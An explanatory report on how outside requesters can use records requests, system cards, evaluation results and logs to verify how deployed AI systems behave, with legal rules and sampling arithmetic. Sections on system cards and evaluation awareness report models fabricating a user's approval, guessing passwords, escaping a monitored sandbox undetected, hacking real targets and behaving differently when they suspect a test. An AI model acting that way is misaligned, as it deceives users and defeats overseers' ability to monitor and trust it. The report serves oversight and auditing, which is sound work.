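# How outside parties can use information requests to verify the behavior of AI systems in use

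## Who asks, whom they ask, and what there is to ask for

An information request is a demand from someone outside an organization for records about a product or decision, or for the chance to examine the product or decision. Unions, auditors, journalists, citizens and procurement officers (who buy goods and services for a public body or a firm) make such requests to learn how an artificial intelligence (AI) system behaves in use. They may want to know, for instance, whether a hiring tool scores men and women alike, or whether a city's chatbot gives correct answers about housing aid. The company that trained the system or the company that sold it holds most of the evidence, and the requester often has no dealings with either.

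### From the developer to the resident

In 2024 Denver launched Sunny, a chatbot that answers residents' questions about city services. According to Westword, a Denver newspaper, the city bought it from Citibot, which uses technology from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The three-year contract costs $184,000 for the first year and about $100,000 for each of the next two. The City of Palo Alto's *Palo Alto Pilots New AI Chatbot Service Enhancing Public Information* (2025) announces another Citibot chatbot.

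AWS describes what happens after a resident types a question to a different city's assistant. A search service pulls relevant passages from the city's indexed pages. Claude, a language model trained by Anthropic, writes an answer from those passages. A database stores the conversation so that the resident can ask follow-up questions. The city's team could swap models during testing.

The developer in such a chain is the company that trained the model, here Anthropic. The vendor sells the AI product and may be the developer, a reseller, or a firm that builds on someone else's model. The deployer is the organization that uses the system on people, such as a city, an employer or a hospital. The chain ends with the person affected, who asked about a parking fine or applied for a job. That person deals with the deployed system, which is the model together with its instructions, filters, tools,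 data sources and settings. The instructions usually include a system prompt, the standing text that a vendor or deployer gives the model before any user writes to it.

Each party can see different evidence about an AI system's behavior. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a financial firm's AI assistant begins steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm can compare its logs, its prompts and the documents the assistant retrieved, but it cannot look inside the model. The model's developer can check whether someone tampered with the training data. An outside regulator sees only the harmful answers and reaches the least certain conclusion of the three.

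Real chains of AI suppliers and users are more complicated. The police-equipment company Axon makes Draft One, which uses a variant of OpenAI's ChatGPT to turn audio from officers' body cameras into draft police reports. The digital-rights group EFF investigated Draft One in 2025 and published its findings that July.

| Party | What it usually holds | In the Draft One chain, as of mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
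| Developer | Weights, training data, internal test results | OpenAI: the underlying model |
| Vendor | Product design, filters, usage records | Axon: an internal record of which reports used the tool |
| Deployer | Contract, settings, manuals, emails, some logs | Police: activity logs, officer by officer, and the finished reports |
| Person affected | Their own exchange with the system, or its result | The person in the report: at most the finished text |

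When a Politico reporter asked the police in Frederick, Colorado, for AI-written reports in August 2024, the department struggled to find them. Axon, the vendor, first told the department that no filter for such reports existed, then exported the list from its own tracking. The department thus depended on its vendor to meet its own duty to answer. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, could find more than 3,000 such reports without help, using a keyword search, because it required officers to add a line disclosing the tool. No request could have produced the first drafts, because Axon's tool, Draft One, discarded each one when the officer closed the window. An Axon product manager told police customers that this was "by design", to spare them "disclosure headaches".

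### Four kinds of material

Model cards are the least sensitive material. A model card is the developer's summary of a model's training, intended uses, test scores and known risks, written for readers outside the company. The developer chooses what to include. A system card does the same for the model together with its safeguards. Vendors fill in similar forms. The GovAI Coalition, an alliance of American state and local governments, asks vendors 23 open-ended questions in its FactSheet.

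An evaluation result is the outcome of a defined test, such as an error rate on a set of questions. Developers publish many headline scores but keep much of the underlying detail private. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), public material rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or reveals whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding.

Logs are more sensitive because they contain other people's words. A log is a stored record of what a deployed system received, produced and did, ideally with times and version labels. It can expose a resident's medical question, an official's unfinished policy memo and sometimes the vendor's system prompt. Logs also record real use, which tests do not. Athens County Independent's *Athens chatbot helps some users, frustrates others* reported that chat logs from the city's chatbot in Athens, Ohio, showed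 that many users did not know its limits and grew frustrated with it.

Companies guard the weights most closely. These are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run, study and alter the model. A developer that sells access to a closed model is in effect selling the use of its weights, and it cannot recall a leaked copy.

Many useful documents fall outside these four kinds. EFF asked dozens of police agencies for their Draft One settings, contracts, training manuals, pilot evaluations and emails with Axon. Some agencies claimed the settings were exempt from disclosure, while others sent a screenshot. That screenshot can matter more to a requester than a model card because it shows a choice the deployer made about its own system.

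### Levels of access

A requester can also ask to examine the system itself. Black-box access lets the requester only send inputs to the system and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible words. White-box access adds access to the weights and the model's internal activity. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access in roughly this way and counts the ability to retrain the model as white-box too. A black-box tester may have to ask the same question hundreds of times to learn how often a rare bad answer comes up, while someone who can read the probabilities can estimate this from far fewer tries.

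The term "grey-box" has more than one meaning. Dehghantanha and Homayoun apply it to a party that has logs, system prompts and configuration but cannot see inside the model, which describes most deployers. This report uses it only for access to partial internal signals, and refers to logs and system prompts by name. Charnock and colleagues also distinguish access to a model from information about it, and treat the time an evaluator gets as a third category. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) calls information about a model "outside-the-box access", which includes code, documentation, data and internal test results.

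Access to an AI system tends to depend on who is asking. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) assigns white-box access to a company's own teams, an intermediate level to regulators and trusted auditors, and black-box access to outside researchers, civil society and users. Outsiders sometimes lack even black-box access. For Route Fifty's *I tested 3 city AI chatbots. Here's what they actually do* (2026), the AI-governance researcher Katryna Peart tried to question several city chatbots from a browser. Phoenix and Detroit required an app or a phone, and Palo Alto's chatbot was down because of a fault between Citibot and the company that runs the city's website. A job applicant rejected by a scoring tool has even less information, with only one input to examine and perhaps not even the score.

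### What evidence must do to verify behavior in use

Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. A requester therefore needs a claim first. "This tool passes equally qualified men and women at the same rate" might be specific enough to verify, but "this tool is fair" is not. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* adds that an auditor must also fix the scope, meaning which components the audit includes, and the criteria for calling the claim supported. Evidence about a system in use must be authentic, concern the version and configuration in use, and cover the behavior in question.

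Evidence is authentic if it is what it purports to be, such as the log as the system wrote it or the outputs that ordinary users get. A company can make evidence inauthentic without forging anything. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 Reuters report that Meta watched which keywords Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library, ran the same searches itself and deleted what turned up.

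Godinot and colleagues also calculate how little tampering can make a fairness test give the wrong result. Suppose an auditor sends 400 cases to a scoring tool, 200 from each of two groups, and compares the approval rates. Each answer the company changes moves one group's rate by half a percentage point. If the gap between the groups exceeds the permitted limit by one point, the company can pass by changing two answers. If the auditor planted 20 cases with known answers among the 400, Godinot and colleagues' formula gives only about a one in ten chance of catching the tampering, even if the company could not tell which cases were planted.

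The condition about version is harder to satisfy than it sounds, because a name does not identify a model precisely. According to Route Fifty's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026), New York City's public report on its AI tools lists GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as the basis of a health-department tool named HELIX. That information is helpful but dates quickly. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked language models to decide on investments in a startup while varying only the founder's name and university, first in September 2025 and again a year later. By then the providers had retired two of the original four models and withdrawn a third model from the access route Facchini had used. The fourth, a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name. Given identical prompts, with 5,400 calls in each round, it showed a significantly different pattern of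 bias. Its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its earlier size.

Facchini cannot say what changed behind the model name, and the first-round records do not include the model label that the server returned. The cause hardly matters to anyone relying on the 2025 result, because the bias remained but the number was out of date. New York City's rules for automated hiring tools let a bias audit count as evidence for up to a year.

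Configuration can change a system's behavior while the model stays the same. Peart found that the city chatbot in Winter Haven, Florida, could not discuss the city's crime problems, yet when asked about homelessness it added that police had removed 25 unlawful campsites since May 2025. Peart attributes this to whoever configured the chatbot. A model card for the underlying model could not have included this behavior.

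Coverage fails when the evidence is genuine and current but concerns something else. Sunny, the Denver chatbot, gave Peart detailed answers about crime, with links to city reports, and listed five housing programs with their eligibility rules. But when Peart asked what the city was doing about homelessness, Sunny treated the policy question as a request to send someone out and replied, "What is the address of the issue?" Sunny would have scored well on a test set made up only of crime and housing questions.

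Written disclosures have the same weakness. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines 39 completed GovAI FactSheets. In one, a vendor answered a question about performance by reporting a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". This may well be true, and a buyer may want to know it, but it doesn't show the error rate of those reports.

### Rights and favors

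A requester's right to any of this depends on their relationship with the party they ask. Citizens have a right to information from public bodies under freedom-of-information laws, workers and their unions from employers under labor law, and buyers from sellers under a contract. If the other party refuses, the requester can go to a court or another body that can order disclosure.

Developers mostly choose whether to give outsiders access to their unreleased models or internal records. Brundage and colleagues describe one-off contracts that the public rarely sees the terms of and that can give the developer strong influence over an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works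 inside a developer's offices and systems, needs the developer's agreement to be there.

Most legal rights to information apply to the deployer, because records laws bind public bodies, labor law binds employers and contracts bind their signatories. To a resident or a job applicant, the developer is none of these. There is also a reason in principle, which is that the deployer chose to use the system on people and so has to answer for the results. New York City, for example, makes employers that use hiring tools responsible for commissioning a bias audit. Facchini points out a flaw in this arrangement. When the model comes from another company, the deployer must explain a system whose central part that company controls and can change without telling the deployer.

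Some European Union rules do apply to developers. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to write technical documentation, as Kuehnert and colleagues note, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. But neither gives a union or a journalist the right to get information from a developer.

A right to request records from a deployer can still cover records stored outside the deployer's own computers. CSDA's *Public Records Act Meets AI* (2026), guidance from an association of Californian local agencies, warns that AI records may be in vendor-controlled logs and that this does not necessarily prevent disclosure if the agency can retrieve them. Reporters in Washington State asked nearly a dozen cities for two years of staff conversations with ChatGPT, and Bellingham and Everett answered fastest and most fully, according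 to OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025). Researchers later used the same kind of request to assemble *GovChat*, a collection of 3,216 such conversations from 15 state and local jurisdictions. The cities could release conversations because they could retrieve them, but they could not have released ChatGPT's weights or training data. A vendor that resells another company's model often can't release that model's weights or training data either.

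## What model cards and evaluation results show about a system in use

Developers post a model card or system card when they release a model, so a requester needs no right to information to read it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of September 1 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is a recent example and is more than 200 pages long. Fable and Mythos have the same weights. Anthropic sells Fable to everyone and gives vetted organizations access to Mythos, which has looser safeguards in fields such as biology. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next pair in November, with the same arrangement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz found no meaningful change in the newer card's training summary.

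### Reading a system card item by item

In its short training summary, Anthropic says it used "a proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated. It also says that the model's knowledge ends in June 2026 and that its web crawler, ClaudeBot, does not visit pages that require a password. Outsiders can check small parts of this. Website owners can look for ClaudeBot in their server records, and anyone can ask the model about events before and after June 2026. Readers have to take the rest on trust, including which datasets were used and in what proportions. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods of the previous pair of models as undisclosed. Most requesters lose less from these gaps than they might expect, because even a full list of training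 data would not show whether a city's chatbot gives the right income limit for housing aid.

Anthropic sets out intended uses mainly in a separate usage policy, which lists prohibited uses and extra requirements for high-risk ones. A requester can verify little in a statement of intended use but can hold the deployer to it. For example, business customers that serve minors must add safeguards. Parents who learn that a school's tutoring tool runs on Claude can ask the school what those safeguards are and judge the answer without Anthropic's help.

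Test scores fill most of the card, and Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. An outsider with a paid account can rerun a public benchmark, but not always under the same conditions. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Norwegian research institute Simula reports that some headline results in the June card depend on internal test frameworks, large computing budgets or configurations that public customers cannot get. Simula adds that this is common in the industry, and that Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI and Google about contamination, in which test questions leak into the training data and can inflate scores.

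Outsiders can confirm that a safeguard exists by triggering it, but showing that it withstands a determined attacker takes far more work. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce working cyberattacks. It never succeeded with Fable 5.1 alone, but it did in four sessions by also using a weaker model. Only Anthropic's summary of this result is public.

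Some safeguards are also invisible to the user, so a tester cannot tell whether a model is bad at a task or a safeguard is limiting it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) drew attention to a passage in the June card about hidden measures that make Claude less effective at helping to build competing AI models. Anthropic later revised the passage.

The known failures are probably the most believable part of a card, since a company has little reason to invent them. In one case, a system required the user's explicit approval before deleting anything, and Fable 5.1 made up a quote from the user. In another test, Anthropic gave its models a login screen but no password, and all of them tried to guess one in every run. An outsider could build a similar test, but nobody outside Anthropic can check its claim that Fable 5.1 got around restrictions in under 0.01% of monitored responses during internal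 use.

A list of failures can be accurate but incomplete. Anthropic had an older model, Mythos 5, compare a draft of the card's alignment chapter with internal staff discussions. Mythos 5 wrote that the draft was accurate but included two further observations of worrying behavior only in aggregate. Anthropic replied that outside partners had made those observations and that it needed a third party's approval to describe them.

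Cards also change after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on June 9. Two days later the company corrected several charts labeled with the wrong model's name. It also corrected which setting the card listed as Fable 5's best on one test. A requester who relies on a card should keep a dated copy.

### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic count of what developers publish. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how a company built its model, the model itself, and what happens after release. Seven companies submitted reports on their own flagship models, and the Index team prepared the reports for the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*.

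The average score was 40 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and how people use the models after release and what effects this has. The lack of information about use after release matters most to requesters, because they are asking about systems in use.

The average score had been 58 a year earlier, and Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* cautions that the 2025 edition changed its indicators, so the two averages are not fully comparable. Companies that sell only to businesses did much better than the rest. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that they earned around five times as many points on average on the indicators about how a model was built. One likely reason is that business buyers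 ask for this information before they sign.

The Index awards a point when a company discloses something, whether or not anyone has confirmed it. It scored Anthropic on Claude 4 and OpenAI on o3, which are now old models. The scores are a better guide to a company's disclosure habits than to any product on sale today.

### What the law makes developers publish

Several laws now require some of this disclosure, but they differ in who receives it.

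| Rule | What it covers | Who gets it | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Summary of training content | The public | Since August 2025 for new models |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Technical documentation, including test results | Regulators, on request | Same |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | The model's capabilities and limits | Companies that build the model into their own AI systems | Same |
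| California's SB 53 | Intended uses and restrictions; from the largest developers, also summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | The public | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety framework; serious incidents | The public; the state | From January 2027 |
| US health-IT certification rule | 31 "source attributes" of a predictive tool | Users of certified health-record software | Since January 2025 |

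The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give test results to regulators. Developers must also give companies that build on a model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, but the Act's minimum list of that information does not include test results. A city that buys a finished chatbot is not one of these companies, but its vendor usually is, so the city can ask the vendor for whatever documentation it received from the developer. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that fail to meet these duties.

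California's law gives the public more information, but mostly about catastrophic risk, meaning incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A hiring tool that rejects qualified women falls far below that threshold. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million. New York's act has a similar focus and also requires developers to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. For federal purchases, the US budget office tells agencies which documents to request from vendors.

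The American health-IT rule comes closest to what a requester needs. A federal office issued it in January 2024 for makers of certified health-record software. If they supply a predictive tool, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, they must let users see 31 facts about it. These include how well the tool performed on data from a different source than its training data, and how often someone rechecks it. In December 2025 the same office proposed removing these requirements. Even if it does, a hospital can still copy the list into its purchase contract.

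### Why a good score may not carry over

Even if a requester believes every number in the model card, the deployed system may behave differently from what the card reports. The simplest reason would be that the developer tested a different configuration.

In Anthropic's test of harmful requests, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time through the API, the interface on which other companies build their products, with no system prompt. On claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, the figure rose to 99.53% with a near-final version of the system prompt used there. The model failed about eleven times as often in the API configuration. In longer test conversations about child safety, it behaved appropriately throughout in 84% of cases on the API and in all cases on claude.ai. Anthropic encourages companies that use the API to write their own safety instructions.

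A vendor that builds a city chatbot on the API uses its own system prompt, so neither figure describes that chatbot.

A model's score can mostly reflect the behavior of a different model. The security company Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 as a coding assistant against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. The attack worked in 9.26% of attempts. But Anthropic's filters had sent 95% of the answered requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 itself answered 369 requests, and no attack on those succeeded. The 9.26% figure may be the right one for a customer whose product has the same filters, but it is weak evidence about Fable 5.1 on its own.

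Specialist testers also get settings wrong. Gray Swan discovered that some runs it had labeled "without thinking" in Anthropic's earlier cards had let the model reason before answering, because the API's default had changed and the testers had not set the option explicitly. A requester should therefore ask for the settings the software recorded rather than rely on a tester's description.

A test can also use the right configuration and still not resemble local use. Anthropic ran the harmful-request test in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. A city where many residents write in Spanish or Vietnamese therefore has no results for those languages, and Anthropic notes that the quality of the model's output varies by language. In the longer conversations, another Claude model played the user, following a script outline by Anthropic's policy experts. Real residents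 misspell words, change the subject and ask about two problems at once, and outsiders can't tell from the card how well the simulated users imitate this.

An attack's success rate depends on whether it is measured per attempt or per scenario. Gray Swan's attack worked in 9.26% of attempts but succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios, because each scenario allowed 200 attempts. The per-scenario figure is more useful to a company worried about a persistent attacker, while the per-attempt figure shows how often a single attempt gets through.

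### When the model recognizes the test

Test results are evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use only if it behaves the same way when tested. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts against the wishes of the people it works for (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

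There is less evidence on whether models act on the suspicion that they are being tested. Anthropic had a reviewer with tools for reading the model's internal activity go through transcripts from its own behavioral audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of them, the reviewer found evidence linking awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) cites these figures in a critique, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, and objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behavior, so readers cannot correct the published scores for it.

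A small experiment suggests that models can behave very differently when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a deliberately planted shortcut and counted how often they cheated. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line at the start stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, on a single task, and calls it very tentative, but a developer could run the same kind of comparison on a much larger scale and publish the results.

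Models do not always behave better when they believe they are being tested. In July 2026 AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with live internet access, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replicated the exercise in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. So a requester cannot assume that every evaluation score slightly overstates how well a model behaves in use.

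Experts disagree about how to interpret better results from newer models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a dispute between AISI and Anthropic over whether later models did better in such tests because of improved training or because they noticed the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models' awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

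OpenAI also reports that its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). It monitors its models during training and while its own staff use them. Anthropic's experience shows why a developer would want more than its own tests. Outside evaluators, not Anthropic's internal evaluations, caught the hacking incident and a milder case in which Fable 5.1 read files outside its test environment.

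Monitoring models in use also has limits. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

Most of this research concerns sabotage, cheating and hacking, so its percentages are weak evidence about a chatbot that answers questions about parking. The risk is clearer in a fairness audit, where a system could detect the test because two hundred résumés that are identical except for the name do not look like a normal day's applications. A deployer can reduce this risk by submitting test cases one at a time, in the usual format and among real ones, and checking whether the results differ from those of the formal audit.

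### Wording a request for evaluation results

If asked for its evaluation results, a vendor can simply send a page of benchmark scores copied from the developer's system card. A better request names one claim and covers everything someone else would need to repeat the test behind it.

An outside party should also ask about runs that the tester left out. In one AISI exercise, Mythos 5.2 tried to break out of a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, while a program monitored its actions. It escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Across all runs, the rate is about 16%. Both figures are legitimate, but a reader who sees only one could badly misjudge the model.

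For a city chatbot that answers questions about housing aid, the request could read:

> You state that the assistant answers residents' questions about housing aid correctly. For each test you base this statement on, please send us:
>
> 1. The test set, with the questions, the languages and the answers you counted as correct. If you must keep it confidential, send a random sample of 50 questions and explain how you chose the full set.
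> 2. The date of the test and the full version label of the model, as the server returned it. Please state whether our assistant uses that version today.
> 3. The settings, as your software recorded them: system prompt, data sources, filters, and whether the model reasoned before answering. If a backup model answered any questions, name it and give the share it answered. List every difference from the assistant our residents use.
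> 4. How many times you ran each question, how many runs you left out, and why you left them out.
> 5. Every answer you scored as wrong, in full, and the scoring rule.
> 6. The names of whoever ran the test, whoever paid for it, and whoever decided which results to release.
> 7. Any check you made of whether the model recognized the test, with the results.
>
> If you have no record for an item, please say so under that item.

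The last sentence matters because vendors will often be unable to answer every item, particularly item 7. The city can use a written "we have no record" to identify which parts of the claim it would have to test itself. If the vendor does send the questions and the scoring rule, a city employee can put 50 of the questions to the live chatbot in an afternoon, score the answers, and compare the result with the reported score. If the two scores differ greatly, the city can ask which of the settings in item 3 has changed.

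## What logs show, and how many are needed

For most claims about a system in use, logs are the most direct evidence, provided that someone recorded the right information and kept it. A city chatbot's logs show what it told residents over months, in response to their own wording and under the settings in use at the time, whereas an employee who tests it with 50 questions learns only how it answers an employee on one afternoon. Logs also largely avoid the problem of a model recognizing a test, because the conversations weren't staged.

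### What a usable record contains

The example in this table is an invented record from a city's housing-aid assistant.

| Field | Example | Who usually holds it | When it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and record number | March 3, 2:12 p.m.; no. 48210 | Vendor | With the log |
| Input | A question about the income limit for rent aid | Vendor, sometimes also the developer | When the retention period ends or the user deletes it |
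| Output | The full answer, as the resident saw it | Same | Same |
| System prompt and retrieved passages | Version 14 of the instructions; two city web pages | Vendor, or the deployer if it wrote the prompt | At once, unless the software saves them |
| Model version and settings | The full label that the developer's server returned | Vendor | At once, unless the software saves them |
| Tool calls | A lookup in the city's list of housing programs, with the result | Vendor | Depends on the product |
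| Human override | A clerk corrected the income limit the next day | Deployer, often in a separate case file | With the case file |

Investigators often can't explain a wrong answer from the input and output alone, so they need the log's other fields. If the assistant gave last year's income limit, the cause may be an outdated web page, which only the retrieved passages would reveal. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank evidence about AI systems by how quickly it disappears, and they put the full text that the model received, including the system prompt and the retrieved passages, near the top. The collection of documents that the assistant searches lasts longer but keeps changing, so a copy made in June may differ from what it searched in March.

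The override field matters most when a system advises a person. If a hiring tool recommends rejecting an applicant and the recruiter invites her anyway, a log without that field will wrongly show that she was rejected.

A requester should also ask for a written explanation of each field. The New York Times and other publishers, who are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, say the company told them it had no documentation of what all the fields in its conversation logs mean. They reported this in a July brief asking the court to penalize OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026).

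### Who keeps the records, and for how long

Who controls the logs can differ between products from the same company. According to News Plaintiffs, OpenAI told the court that it does not control the logs of ChatGPT's enterprise version, so an outsider would have to ask the business that uses it. For the consumer version, OpenAI keeps conversations in searchable tables for 30 days and then deletes or compresses them. OpenAI (2025) explained in its own filing that only a few details, such as the creation date, remain searchable after compression. A requester should therefore write early and ask the holder to preserve the records before negotiating over who may see them.

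The EU AI Act sets minimum logging requirements for high-risk systems, which include tools for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. A chatbot that answers questions about parking probably isn't high-risk. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, in enough detail to identify risks and, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun put it, to reconstruct how the system functioned. The company that puts the system on the market and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The Act does not require every field in the table above, and it lets only regulators demand the logs from the company.

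These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Even once the duties apply, six months is a short time to keep logs. An applicant who is turned down in January and learns in September that software scored her may find that the record has been deleted.

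### What logs leave out

Logs leave out people who never used the system, such as residents who gave up because the assistant required an app, or people who didn't apply because software would score them. A requester can get some idea of who is missing by comparing the log with the population. If a fifth of a city's households speak Spanish but only 2% of the conversations are in Spanish, the city can learn little from a low error rate about how well the assistant serves those households.

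Logs also omit whatever the software never stored, such as a phone call the resident made after a confusing answer.

The hardest missing information to obtain is the correct answer in each case. A city employee can look up the correct income limit and check the assistant's answer against it. But nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job, and a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Vadlamani and colleagues list delayed or missing correct answers among the main difficulties in auditing systems after release. An auditor can often solve this problem by joining the log to a second set of records, as researchers at the University of Michigan did in 2021.

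### The Epic sepsis study

Epic sells the record-keeping software that many American hospitals use. Its model for warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, computed a score every 15 minutes. Epic had reported that the model's area under the curve, a measure of accuracy, was 0.76 to 0.83. This measure is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing would give 0.5.

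*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the stored scores with the hospital's own medical records. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, and found that the model had an accuracy of 0.63. At the alert level examined, the model would have raised an alarm in 18% of all stays and missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Of the patients it flagged, 12% had sepsis. It flagged only 183 sepsis cases in which doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

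Epic objected that the researchers had not accounted for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. In October 2022 the health-news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data first.

The original model also seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, another Michigan team, found that its accuracy was 0.62 when they counted only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they counted only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, the model did about as well as chance. They could detect this because every score and order had a timestamp.

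Neither team needed Epic's weights or cooperation. A deployer like the hospital, which held both the scores and the diagnoses, is in a far better position to check a model than most outsiders.

### How many records a requester needs

Suppose a requester draws *n* conversations at random, reads them all and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, each conversation has a chance of 1 − *p* of being clean, and the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

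*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

| Random records, all clean | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A requester needs about 3,000 records with no failures to show that failures are rarer than 1 in 1,000. One failure among the 3,000 raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6 in 1,000. The requester would then need about 4,700 records in total, with no other failures, to bring the bound back to 1 in 1,000.

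Someone also has to read the records. At two minutes each, 3,000 records take 100 hours, and tired readers miss things. If readers catch only 80% of failures and find none in 3,000 records, the sample supports an upper bound on the failure rate of 1.25 in 1,000.

To compare two groups, a requester must first decide which kind of error matters. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica argued that COMPAS was unfair to Black defendants because its rate of false alarms differed by race. The developer, using the same data, replied that a given score was equally reliable for each group.

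Now suppose that an assistant answers 10% of questions wrongly in English and 15% in Spanish. The number of records needed from each group is about:

7.85 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices, a 5% risk of reporting a gap that doesn't exist (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size if it does exist (the power). Smaller gaps require far more records. Telling 10% from 12% takes about 3,800 per group. If only 5% of conversations are in Spanish, a plain random sample would have to contain about 13,700 conversations to include 680 in Spanish. If the log records the language, sampling each language separately requires far fewer conversations.

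Both calculations assume that the records are independent. A requester who received three thousand conversations from the week when the city's website was out of date would learn mostly about that week.

### Who draws the sample

Neither calculation is valid if the vendor picks the records. Suppose an assistant had 100,000 conversations and failed in 2,000 of them. A random sample of 3,000 would contain about 60 failures. But the vendor could send 3,000 of the 98,000 conversations without failures, and the formula would then put the failure rate below 1 in 1,000 when it is really 20 in 1,000. A vendor could also bias the sample unintentionally by leaving out "incomplete" conversations, because people abandon conversations that are going badly.

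The requester can draw the sample without first seeing anyone's messages:

1. Ask for a list of every record number in the period, with the date and language but no content.
2. Compare the total with an independent figure, such as the usage the vendor billed for. If you tried the assistant yourself during the period, check that your own conversations are on the list.
3. Draw the record numbers with a random-number generator, and keep the seed, the starting value that lets anyone repeat the draw.
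4. Ask for exactly those records. If one is missing, the holder should say why and should not replace it.

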